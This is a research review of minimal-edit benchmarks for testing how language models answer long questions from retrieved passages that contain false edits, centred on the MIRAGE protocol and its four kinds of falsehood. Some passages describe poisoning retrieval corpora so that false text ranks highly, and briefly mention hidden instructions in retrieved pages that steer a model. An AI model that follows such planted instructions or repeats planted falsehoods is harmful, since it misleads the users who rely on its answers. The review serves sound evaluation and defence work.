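# Testing long-form question answering on polluted evidence: minimal-edit benchmarks and what they can show

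## Background: answering from retrieved text, and how false passages get in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Developers use RAG because a model's training ends on some date and doesn't cover a company's private files. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters.

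The weakness of the method is that the answer depends on the text the search happens to find. If a passage contains a wrong date, the model may copy it, even if it would have given the right date with no passages at all. Researchers study this by making small false edits to genuine passages and then comparing the answers a model writes from the originals with the answers it writes from the edited copies. The fullest test of this kind for long answers comes from Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, who released it alongside a defence against polluted evidence. (An attack on RAG systems that also goes by the name MIRAGE is unrelated.)

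### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into passages of a workable size. When a question arrives, a program called the retriever scores the passages against it. The oldest retrievers still in wide use, such as BM25, count shared words and give rare words more weight. Most current ones are "dense": an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is then usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

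$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert},$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and keeps the $k$ highest, known as the top $k$. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that takes a second look at the shortlist. Finally the program pastes the surviving passages into the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes its answer. A system that does this with no check on whether the passages are true is vanilla RAG.

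Eletter and colleagues send each benchmark question to Google, store the titles, snippets and URLs of the results, rank them with an embedding model and keep the top 20. They also give a toy example with six passages for the question "Who was Alan Turing?", using invented scores and falsehoods.

| Website | Score | Content | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| britannica.com | 0.92 | Lived 23 June 1912 to 7 June 1954; British mathematician and logician; wartime cryptanalysis | Yes |
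| en.wikipedia.org | 0.86 | Same dates; worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park | Yes |
| historycomputing.blog | 0.81 | Born in Manchester in 1913; later led the Manhattan Project | No |
| plato.stanford.edu | 0.79 | Introduced the Turing machine in 1936 | Yes |
| ww2-archive.net | 0.76 | Joined the US National Security Agency in 1940; designed the Enigma cipher | No |
| biographyfacts.org | 0.72 | Lived until 1962; won the Nobel Prize in Physics | No |

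With $k$ set to 3, the prompt would include the blog's false account but not the accurate passage from the Stanford encyclopedia. With $k$ set to 6, half the evidence would be false. The model might still write a correct biography, since Turing is famous and two of the passages agree on his dates. It might also get Bletchley Park and the Turing machine right but his birthplace wrong. To find out what the passages contributed, researchers ask the same model the same question with no passages. The score of that answer is the no-retrieval baseline.

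Many newer systems are agents, in which the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Retrieved text still ends up in the model's input. An agent that searches again may find a correction, or the same falsehood on another site. The MIRAGE protocol fixes the passages in advance, so it tests how models read evidence, not how well they search for it.

### What is different about long answers

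In long-form question answering, a model answers in one or more paragraphs that make many separate factual claims. "Tell me a bio of Alan Turing" is an example. Thousands of different biographies would be correct, so a program can't check the answer by comparing it with a single reference string. Exact match, the usual score for short questions such as "When was Alan Turing born?", relies on that comparison.

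Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators break the answers into single facts. Depending on the system, the average answer had 110 to 155 words and contained 26 to 41 facts. In about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others. Errors were also more common towards the end of an answer, which a test made only of short questions could not show. The systems and their error rates are long out of date, but biographies are still dense with facts, and Eletter and colleagues use the same 183 people for one of their four benchmarks.

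A current example comes from *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks. Between 3.6% and 4.6% of the claims made by the model Kimi K3 were unconfirmed, meaning either invented or impossible to verify. That share hardly moved with the length of the answer. The share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim moved a great deal, from 43% in the quarter with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most. Simple arithmetic gives much the same picture: if 4% of claims fail at random, an answer with 35 claims has a 76% chance of containing a failure. (Real failures are less random than this. Depending on the system, the worst tenth of the questions held between 38% and 93% of all unconfirmed claims.)

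A single verdict of right or wrong is therefore of little use for long answers. Most would count as wrong, and a biography with one wrong year would score the same as a biography of the wrong man. Researchers instead split the answer into claims and check each one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reviews variants of this approach. Checking each claim matters especially for polluted evidence, where one false passage may produce only a single bad claim in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

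### What pollution is, and what it is not

Retrieval pollution is the presence of on-topic but false or misleading text among the retrieved passages, whatever its cause. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses "pollution" both for false articles that people generate on purpose and for mistakes that language models make in answer to innocent requests, once those mistakes reach the web. A passage that wrongly says Turing was born in Manchester is pollution whether a careless blogger or a chatbot wrote it.

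Poisoning is the deliberate planting of false content before the search takes place, in order to change the answer. For example, a supplement maker might publish pages about a clinical trial that never happened. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count 42 papers whose main subject is such an attack. A poisoner can write text specifically so that the retriever will find it. Pan and colleagues tried this by restating a false answer in ten different ways and adding these versions to a corpus built from Wikipedia. With BM25 as the retriever, 97% of questions then had planted text among their top ten passages, compared with 73% when the planted text was a lightly falsified copy of a real article. People who are merely mistaken do not write this way, so results on poisoning probably overstate the harm from ordinary error.

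Xu and colleagues also cover instructions hidden in retrieved text, such as a line in a Turing biography telling the model to recommend a certain shop. Every fact on such a page may be true, so fact-checking may not reveal the problem. The harm comes from the model following the instruction.

Irrelevant passages, often called noise, are a milder problem. A search for Turing's childhood might return a page about the Turing Award, which is accurate but unhelpful. Papers differ on where to draw the line between noise and pollution. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that damages passages in four ways, groups factual corruption with contradiction as harm to meaning, and numeric typos with irrelevant material as harm to usefulness. Under this report's definition, a typo that turns 1912 into 1921 is pollution, because a model that copies it will state something false.

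Outdated passages are harder to classify, because they were true when written. Until 2024, American courts deferred to federal agencies on unclear statutes under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court then overruled it, but older legal guides that explain it are still online. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly with no passages and added one outdated document. Without any instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving nothing relevant. Outdated text therefore has much the same effect as pollution, but the remedy is different. When Ahmed and colleagues added an explicit statement of when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger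 models switched to the current answer almost every time. Such a statement would not help with an altered birth year, which was never true.

Finally, a passage can conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. Whether it does depends on the model as much as on the passage. An accurate report of last week's election conflicts with what a model learned a year ago, while a false passage about an obscure botanist causes no conflict if the model has learned nothing about the botanist. Pollution that causes no conflict may be the most dangerous kind.

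Passages can also disagree for reasons other than error. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) lists change over time, ambiguity and real uncertainty alongside error. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset, which mixes ambiguity, misinformation and noise in one test for this reason. If two people share a name, passages may give two birth dates that are both correct, and a system that discards whatever disagrees would lose one of them.

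### Why relevance ranking lets false passages through

A retriever measures how close a passage is to the question, regardless of whether the passage is true. "Alan Turing was born in London in 1912" and "Alan Turing was born in Manchester in 1913" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so they are about equally relevant to a question about who Turing was.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether retrievers can tell a true sentence from a slightly altered copy. They gave retrievers an opening sentence and four continuations, one true and three with a small factual change. In one item, the true continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and an altered copy mentions a "Wireless Bill". The retrievers typically chose the true continuation between 25% and 35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The language models those retrievers were built from chose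 it 60% to 70% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, since the language models chose the most probable continuation and the retrievers chose the most similar one, a task they weren't trained for. But RAG systems rank text by similarity, and in this test similarity was barely better than chance at identifying the true continuation.

The same paper also shows what retrievers do well. When Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other questions to the best retriever's four choices, its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. They read the drop as further evidence of weakness, but a random pick from a thousand sentences would be right only 0.1% of the time. The retriever was evidently good at rejecting sentences about other subjects, but not at telling apart near-copies about the right one. Pollution therefore needs to be studied separately from noise, which ranking filters out fairly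 well.

Other retriever biases can cause a false passage to rank above a true one. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers favour short passages, early mentions and literal matches with the question's wording, sometimes over the passage that contains the evidence. When Wu and colleagues reworded true sentences to look less like the query, two systems that had previously chosen correctly did so only about 30% of the time.

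However, all eight retrievers tested in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tended to favour answers that the underlying model already scored as likely. The paper compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained, and the correlations were modest, from 0.21 to 0.52. For someone as famous as Turing, this bias could push a passage with the wrong birthplace slightly down the list. But it reflects familiarity, not accuracy, so it offers little protection where the model has little information, and it favours the old answer when the facts have changed.

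False passages can often reach the prompt even when they make up a tiny share of a large collection. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues told a model to change as few details of a real article as possible so that it supported a false answer, much as minimal-edit tests do now. They added about 2,300 of these passages to a corpus of 21 million. A dense retriever returned at least one of them in its top ten results for 67% of the questions. The retriever dates from 2020 and each fake targeted a specific question, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a present-day search goes wrong.

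Comparing passages with the question does not expose a falsehood, so many defences compare passages with each other. They usually use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The London and Manchester sentences contradict each other, and both are neutral towards "Turing worked at Bletchley Park". An NLI model classifies only the relation between two texts, so two sentences that repeat the same falsehood will support each other.

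A minimal-edit test puts a false passage directly into the evidence, without addressing how it would get past the retriever. The tester knows exactly what changed and can compare answers written from otherwise similar text. But what does a drop in a model's score after the edits measure? And does the result predict how the model will handle the false and misleading text that real searches return, which nobody made by changing a few words of a true passage?

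## What counts as a minimal edit

A drop in score after the edits measures the effect of falsehood only if the edits changed nothing else. Minimal-edit tests aim for this with matched pairs, each made up of a genuine passage and a copy in which something is now false or misleading and everything else is unchanged.

In a matched pair, the edited copy has the same topic, length and style as the original, so these can't explain a difference between the biographies a model writes from them. Suppose a researcher instead used accurate encyclopedia articles about Alan Turing for one biography and inaccurate blog posts about him for the other. If the second biography was worse, the false statements might be the cause, but so might other differences between the sources. Blog posts tend to be shorter and chattier, and they may cover Turing's death at length and omit his mathematics, which would leave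 the model with less to report. Pairing also controls for differences between subjects. Turing is easier to write about than an obscure botanist, but this affects both biographies of him equally.

A minimal-edit benchmark only works if the edited copy is the same as the original apart from the falsehood. This is hard to arrange because the facts in a passage support each other. If an editor changes only one fact, the passage may contradict itself. Changing everything connected to that fact avoids the contradiction but produces a different text.

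### From contrast sets to rewritten passages

Small edits address a problem with ordinary test sets, which often contain accidental shortcuts. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can score well by relying on such words without understanding the sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts alter existing test items just enough to change the correct answer. For example, if a sentence says an astronaut followed a normal career "once" NASA picked her, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Any shortcut in the unchanged text gives the same answer for both versions, so it is wrong for one of them. On ten datasets, models did worse on the altered items than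 on the originals, by up to 25%.

Formally, a contrast set around an item $x$ is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct answer to the altered item $x'$, $d$ is a measure of distance between texts and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Gardner and colleagues chose no particular $d$ or $\varepsilon$ and relied on the judgement of the experts making the edits. They also warned that contrast sets can only reveal weaknesses. A model that passes may still fail on some other edit that nobody tried. The same is true of polluted evidence: a model that resists altered years may still fall for an invented committee.

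*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automates the edit. Its program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. For example, "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. This method takes little effort and is exact, and the tester knows what the new answer should be.

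Longpre and colleagues wanted models to follow the edited passage, which is the opposite of the goal in a pollution test. They counted "Taiwan" as a success and took "Germany" as a sign that the model was answering from its training data. The models, small by today's standards, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. The same edited passage can therefore test whether a model follows the evidence or resists it, depending on which answer the tester counts as right.

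As a control, the program also replaced the answer in some passages with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These edits change the wording without making the text false, so if a model's answer gets worse, the change in wording is responsible.

### People against machines

The closest forerunner of today's pollution tests is *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), by Pan, Kan and colleagues, several of whom later worked on the 2023 paper on misinformation from language models. The 2021 team took 2,036 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading comprehension questions, and made false versions of them in two ways.

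Crowd workers wrote one set of edited passages by hand. Each worker had to make more edits than the passage had sentences, and at least one edit had to rewrite half a sentence or more. A program made the other set. It hid a span of text, had the language model BART fill the gap with something different, and moved on to the next span. Later edits could therefore fit earlier ones. For example, after "Santa Clara" became "Atlanta", the program could change "California" to "Georgia". In one version it hid names, dates and numbers, and in another it hid grammatical phrases of any kind.

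The researchers then added the fakes to a corpus of a million genuine passages, retrieved five passages per question with BM25, and had five models extract answers. The best of the five, DeBERTaV3, scored as follows.

| Fakes added to the corpus | Number of fakes | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.3% |
| Written by crowd workers | 2,023 | 58.2% |
| Phrases refilled by the program | 19,796 | 50.9% |
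| Names, dates and numbers refilled | 18,233 | 48.7% |
| All of the above | about 40,000 | 48.1% |
| Answers to the test questions refilled | 10,101 | 29.5% |

The last row shows how much it helps an attacker to know the questions in advance. The program wrote about ten fakes per passage and the crowd workers only one, which may explain why the program's fakes appear more damaging in the other rows. For a fairer comparison, Pan and colleagues gave the models one real passage along with three fakes of it: one by a person and two by the program, one with new names and one with new phrases. Most of the wrong answers came from the program's two fakes, but that is roughly what chance would produce, so we can safely conclude only that people had no clear advantage.

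The fakes also misled human readers. On 500 questions, crowd workers answered 86.6% correctly when the real passage came with three unrelated ones, and 69.1% when it came with the three fakes. DeBERTaV3's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 75.0%.

These edits were not minimal, since every crowd-written passage had more changes than sentences. Under the study's guidelines, workers did have to keep passages coherent enough that readers would not see through them at once, avoiding phrases such as "New York City, California". Yet the model answer in the guidelines opens by describing Super Bowl 50 as "the 48th Super Bowl Game".

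### Small edits leave clues behind

Incoherence matters because models react to it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested entity substitution on chatbots. One altered passage made London the capital of the USA but still placed the Washington Monument there. Asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., despite an instruction to use the passage. In two families of open models, the larger model kept its original answer more often than the smaller one, perhaps because it was better at noticing the incoherence.

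Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write passages from scratch to support the false answers, and the models' resistance mostly disappeared. When two such passages were the only evidence, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%. The researchers concluded that false evidence persuades models only when it is coherent.

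That is plausible, but the comparison is not matched, because the new passages differ from name swaps in more than coherence. One of them, in which Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website and mentions the royal palace and the seat of government. It also repeats its claim and includes arguments for it, which a name swap does not add. Coherence, repetition and appeals to authority all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the passages persuasive, an ambiguity that matched pairs are meant to avoid.

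### The MIRAGE rules

The edits in the MIRAGE protocol fall between swapping a name and writing a new passage. Eletter and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each retrieved passage. They give it the question, the passage and one of four kinds of falsehood to introduce. It returns the altered passage with a label and a short explanation of the error that only the researchers see.

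The copy must stay on the same subject, keep a neutral, encyclopedic tone and contain at least one checkable error, such as a wrong year or place. It may not be absurd, rely on vague comparisons, or contain comments on its own truth, citations or web addresses. It should preserve 50–80% of the original's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the "token change" may not exceed 0.75.

Eletter and colleagues do not define token change. A common measure of edit size comes from Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They count the fewest words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the copy, a number called the Levenshtein distance, and divide it by the length of the original:

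$$\text{size}(p, \tilde p) = \frac{\text{Lev}(p, \tilde p)}{|p|},$$

where $p$ is the original passage, $\tilde p$ the copy and $|p|$ the number of words in the original.

The MIRAGE budget is generous by this measure. A rewrite of a 100-word passage could keep 50 words, replace the other 50 and add 25 more. It would satisfy both limits, because it would preserve 50% of the original and have a size of exactly 0.75, yet 75 of its 125 words would be new. Ross and colleagues built a program that makes the smallest edit it can find that changes how a classifier labels a text. Its edits averaged 0.17 in size for film reviews, where they were comparable to edits by people, and 0.33 for reading-comprehension passages. The MIRAGE cap on size is more than twice the larger average.

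The upper end of the range is also odd, because a rule to preserve 50–80% of the tokens, read literally, would forbid an edit that preserves 95%, which is the kind of edit "minimal" ordinarily describes. Probably 50% is the floor and the range describes what the researchers expected. But the published instructions to GPT-4o-mini don't include these numbers, so some later step must have applied them. The paper doesn't describe that step or report how large the edits were, and the typical edit may be far smaller than the rule allows.

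Of the four kinds of falsehood, the "conflicting" kind fits the word "minimal" poorly, because the protocol calls for paraphrasing the passage as well as reversing a checkable claim, for example by turning "was not convicted" into "was convicted". Removing one word is enough to reverse that claim, but paraphrasing may change every sentence without adding to the falsehood. If the model then writes a worse answer, the false claim, the new wording, or both could be the cause.

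A control like the alias swaps of Longpre and colleagues would separate the two. GPT-4o-mini could rewrite each passage twice, once keeping it true and once making it false. If $S$ is the score of the answers, the total drop then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{false}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{true rewrite}})}_{\text{effect of rewriting}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{true rewrite}} - S_{\text{false}})}_{\text{effect of falsehood}}.$$

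The MIRAGE protocol does not include rewritten passages that remain true. Its clean passages are unedited search results, while GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the false ones, so the test measures only the combined effect of false content and rewriting. Rewriting could increase or decrease that effect. A paraphrase might drop details and leave the model with less to report, or it might turn a messy search snippet into prose that is easier to copy from. The score drops that Eletter and colleagues report are so large that rewriting is unlikely to explain most of them, but it could more easily explain a gap of a few points between two models.

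### The UN Charter example

The paper's example of a conflicting edit is much smaller than the rules allow. The original is a two-sentence, 43-word passage about the Charter of the United Nations.

| Detail | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of signing | 26 June 1945 | 26 June 1950 |
| Place of signing | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Date of coming into force | 24 October 1945 | 24 October 1950 |
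| Event that ended with the signing | United Nations Conference on International Organization | Unchanged |

Four words differ: "1945" becomes "1950" twice, "San" becomes "Los" and "Francisco" becomes "Angeles". The copy keeps 39 of the 43 words, or 91%, and the size of the edit is 4/43, about 0.09. This is a minimal edit in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the stated range of 50–80% if we take that range literally. It also involves no paraphrase, although the definition of its category requires one.

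The edit is partly consistent. Both years shift by the same amount, so the Charter still comes into force four months after the signing. But the mention of the United Nations Conference on International Organization is unchanged. In the original passage, the Charter was signed at the conclusion of that conference, which ended in San Francisco in June 1945. In the altered copy, the same conference ends in Los Angeles five years later. The copy also still describes the Charter as the founding document of the United Nations, which implies that the organisation was founded in 1950.

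The altered sentence is logically possible, and only a reader who knew about the conference would notice that it doesn't fit the false date. The conference's name is a clue, like the Washington Monument in the passage about London. If models with enough historical knowledge use such clues to reject the false date, tests built from edits like this one will understate the harm from a falsehood whose author made the surrounding details consistent with it. Eliminating the clue would mean renaming or removing the conference, which would make the edit larger.

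The example also shows why a word limit is a poor guide to how many false claims an edit contains. These four words produce three false claims, and a long answer might repeat all of them. A copy that paraphrased half the passage might contain only one. Since researchers score long answers claim by claim, it would be more natural to limit the number of false claims per passage, but the MIRAGE rules require only that there be at least one.

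### What makes an edit valid

For an edit to be usable, the edited copy must be false or misleading, stay on topic, read fluently, and no longer contain the original answer. Nothing except the falsehood should mark it as a fake.

To check that a copy is false, testers usually compare it with another text. Xie and colleagues used an NLI model to confirm that each new passage supported the intended false answer. The model was right in 99% of the 200 cases they checked by hand. An NLI model could also confirm that a copy contradicts its original, but a contradiction proves the copy false only if the original was true. The MIRAGE originals are whatever Google returned, so a few may have been wrong already, and an edit could correct one by accident.

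Staying on topic is the easiest condition to meet, because retrievers barely distinguish a true sentence from a near-copy with one fact altered. A tester can check that the copy is still on topic by seeing whether the retriever ranks it about where it ranked the original. In the MIRAGE protocol, the copy replaces the original, so it reaches the model whether or not a search would have found it. A heavy rewrite could therefore stay in the evidence even after losing the words that made the original relevant.

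Researchers can check the fluency of an edit with human graders or with a language model. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, graders accepted 84% of same-type swaps as grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. Ross and colleagues measured how well a language model could guess each word of the text when that word was hidden, before and after the edit. A ratio of the two scores near 1 means the edited text reads about as naturally as the original, and their edits scored between 0.97 and 0.98. Neither method would catch the UN Charter problem, because the altered sentence is fluent.

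The requirement that an edit remove the original answer is easier to meet for short-answer questions than for long-form ones. A program can replace every "Germany" with "Taiwan", though it may miss "German submarines" two lines later. A biography has no single answer to remove. If an edit moves Turing's birth from 1912 to 1921 but the passage still has him dying in 1954 at the age of 41, a model can work out the true year. It would then appear to resist false evidence when it had only used correct evidence from the same passage. The MIRAGE rules require the editor to introduce an error but not to remove other evidence of the correct answer.

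Traces of the editing are the hardest flaw to rule out. If one language model writes all the false passages, its phrasing may reveal which passages are false. *RAGStress* used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for every corrupted document, and warns that the results may carry a "generator signature". Two of the five systems it tested were also Claude models, and that style may have been more natural or familiar to them than to the others. The MIRAGE protocol has the same weakness, because GPT-4o-mini writes the false passages and is also one of the five models that answer from them. Gardner and colleagues had raised a related concern, advising against involving a model in making the edits because the test may end up reflecting that model's quirks.

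MIRAGE bars citations and web addresses from its copies to prevent giveaways, but the originals can contain them. Where an original does, their absence from the copy becomes a clue. Testers could look for traces of editing by training a classifier to separate the copies from the originals, although a classifier with enough general knowledge might succeed by recognising the false facts. If it could also separate the originals from rewrites that keep the facts true, it would be responding to style.

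### How often edits fail

Human audits give some idea of how many edits meet such conditions. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to insert conflicts into material from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The resulting dataset, NQ-Conflict, has 500 samples. People checked 100 of them and found the intended conflict in 91%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

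The audit covers less than a pollution test needs. Besides factual conflicts, NQ-Conflict includes differences of opinion and changes over time, where neither passage has to be false. An accurate insertion also may not be subtle. Wang and colleagues warn of "injection artifacts" and base their main conclusions on two other datasets, which they describe as naturally occurring. But the false passages in one of these, Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA, are the ones ChatGPT was instructed to write.

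Other audits found similar figures. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in passages with same-type swaps, the participants chose the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the right answer in unedited passages. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check of 1,000 edits in *RAG-Stress* (a different benchmark from *RAGStress*) and found that 88.1% met all the criteria.

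Eletter and colleagues report no human check of their edited passages. Annotators reviewed samples of the NLI labels, which record whether one claim supports another, and of the verdicts on claims in the finished answers. They did not check whether the edited passages were false, read naturally or still contained the truth. The four benchmarks contain 15,320 edited passages, one for every passage retrieved, so the researchers don't seem to have dropped any where GPT-4o-mini failed to produce a good fake.

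Edits that fail by leaving a passage true would make pollution look less harmful than it is, so they can't explain the large falls in score. But they mean that a "fully polluted" set could still contain true passages. If the MIRAGE edits failed about as often as those in the ConflictRAG audit, about two passages in a set of 20 would still be true.

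## Four kinds of false passage: unambiguous, conflicting, misleading and fabricated

An edit can make a passage false in several ways. A passage about Turing might give the wrong year for his death, deny that he broke codes, credit him with an award that never existed, or leave out a detail and so change how the rest reads. Eletter and colleagues use four kinds of edit, called perturbation families, so that their results don't depend on a single style of falsehood.

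| Family | Definition | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Change one prominent, checkable fact and leave the rest alone | The International Criminal Court sits in Geneva |
| Conflicting | Paraphrase the passage and reverse a checkable claim, or make a small but consequential change to a number | The UN Charter dates from 1950 in Los Angeles |
| Misleading | Keep some true statements but change the framing, for example by omitting key limits or stressing rare exceptions, without inventing entirely new facts | The hacker Kevin Mitnick serves three years for theft and trespassing |
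| Fabricated | Add plausible details that do not exist, such as an invented committee, study finding or attribution | The America's Cup trophy is the "Silver Cup" and dates from 1820 |

The International Criminal Court example fits its definition well. The edit moves the court from The Hague in the Netherlands to Geneva in Switzerland and changes nothing else in the sentence. Geneva hosts many international organisations, so a reader who didn't know where the court sits would have little reason to doubt the claim.

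The UN Charter example differs from this one mainly in having three altered details instead of one. In the published prompt for GPT-4o-mini, an unambiguous edit alters one checkable fact, and a conflicting edit contradicts a key fact, for example by swapping a date or a name. Any change to a checkable fact contradicts the original, so every unambiguous edit is also conflicting in the ordinary sense of the word. The required paraphrase would distinguish the two kinds, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so GPT-4o-mini could have written the Geneva passage under either heading.

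The Mitnick example does not fit its definition. In the original passage, police arrest Mitnick in 1995 and he spends five years in prison for fraud and illegally intercepting communications. The altered copy moves his death from 2023 to 2022, shortens the prison term to three years and replaces the convictions with theft and trespassing. These are factual errors, and the trespassing conviction is arguably an entirely new fact, which the definition rules out. The only change in framing is that the "various" crimes that led to his arrest become "minor offenses". The copy also describes Mitnick in the present tense straight after giving the date of his death, a slip that might make a model less likely to rely on the passage.

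The America's Cup example mixes contradictions with an addition. In the original, the yacht club that holds the trophy races against one challenger, and the trophy's nickname is the Auld Mug. In the copy, three yachts race, the nickname is the Silver Cup, and the trophy dates from 1820. The new nickname is invented, but it replaces a real one, so it contradicts the original, as does the extra yacht. Only the date is a pure addition, and readers can check it against the first race, which took place in 1851. The passage contains nothing like the invented committees and studies in the definition.

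Much of this overlap comes from the prompt, which requires a checkable error in every copy across all four families. A passage that misled readers purely by omission would break this rule. GPT-4o-mini must also follow "at least one" of the four strategies, so it may combine them, although each passage gets a single label. The published examples are only four of the 15,320 passages, but Eletter and colleagues present them as representative. Given the rule, the other "misleading" passages probably contain false facts too.

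### Where the names came from

All four names appeared earlier in *Worse than Zero-shot?* by Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), which introduced RAGuard, a fact-checking test built from political claims and Reddit posts. The researchers wanted a common vocabulary for evidence that makes a model's task harder, because papers had used different words for it. They divided it into two groups. Non-conflicting evidence, such as unrelated or random text, distracts the model without contradicting the correct answer. Conflicting evidence contradicts all or part of the correct answer, and may be misleading, fabricated or unambiguous.

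"Conflicting" was therefore the broad category that included the other three, whereas in the MIRAGE protocol it is one of four categories at the same level. "Fabricated" has become narrower in MIRAGE. Zeng and colleagues use it for any evidence artificially constructed to include factual errors, which would cover all 15,320 MIRAGE passages, including the one about Geneva.

The meaning of "unambiguous" has changed the most. Zeng and colleagues took the term from QACC, an earlier dataset in which people marked whether genuine, unedited search results disagreed about the answer to a question. In QACC, the word described the question. For example, "Where does the International Criminal Court sit?" has one clear answer, so if two web pages disagree, at least one is wrong. In the MIRAGE protocol, the word describes an edit to a single fact, and the question can be as open as "Tell me a bio of Alan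 Turing".

"Misleading" is the only term that has kept largely the same definition, which emphasizes framing and omission. But the passages it labels are very different. In RAGuard, they are Reddit posts that led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict on a claim, while in MIRAGE they are passages that GPT-4o-mini falsified on request, so a model's results on one are not evidence of how it would perform on the other.

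### A cleaner way to sort passages

Instead of choosing one label, a tester could ask four questions about each edited passage:

- Is any sentence false?
- Does any sentence contradict the original?
- Does the passage add a claim that no available source would either confirm or refute?
- Does the harm come from something left out?

Suppose the original passage reads: "Kevin Mitnick was an American security consultant, author and convicted hacker. Police arrested him in 1995, and he spent five years in prison." The table applies the questions to four invented rewrites, one for each MIRAGE definition.

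| Rewrite | False sentence? | Contradicts the original? | Uncheckable addition? | Harm by omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous: he spent three years in prison | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conflicting: a court acquitted him and he never went to prison | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fabricated: the original, plus "The Harlow Commission later cited his case in a private report on sentencing" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
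| Misleading: "Kevin Mitnick was an American security consultant and author. Police arrested him in 1995." | No | No | No | Yes |

The fabricated and misleading rewrites each have their own pattern of answers, while the unambiguous and conflicting rewrites share one because they are the same kind of edit at different strengths. An acquittal is a more serious error than a prison term two years too short, but this is a difference in size that a tester could record separately.

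All four published MIRAGE examples contain a false sentence that contradicts the original. None depends mainly on an omission or an addition that can't be checked. If the remaining passages are similar, the benchmark mostly tests one kind of falsehood, despite its four labels.

### Which kinds do the most harm?

The MIRAGE results don't show which kind of false passage causes bad answers, because Eletter and colleagues mixed the four kinds almost equally and report no separate scores. The fully polluted sets contain 3,891 unambiguous, 3,862 fabricated, 3,793 misleading and 3,774 conflicting passages. A model reads 20 passages for each question, averaging about five of each kind, so any kind could be responsible for a bad answer.

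A direct test would be to edit all 20 passages in one way, repeat this for the other families, and compare the scores. The number of false claims per passage would need to stay the same across families, or one family might look more harmful only because its passages contain more errors. It would take less work to trace each false claim in the existing answers back to the passage that introduced it, since every passage already has a label.

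In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error to test how far a value can move from the truth before a model stops adopting it. They had GPT-4o write nearly 1,300 short questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. With each question, they gave the model one document containing an altered answer. Most altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. Changes to names ranged from slight to comical, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

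The further a value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

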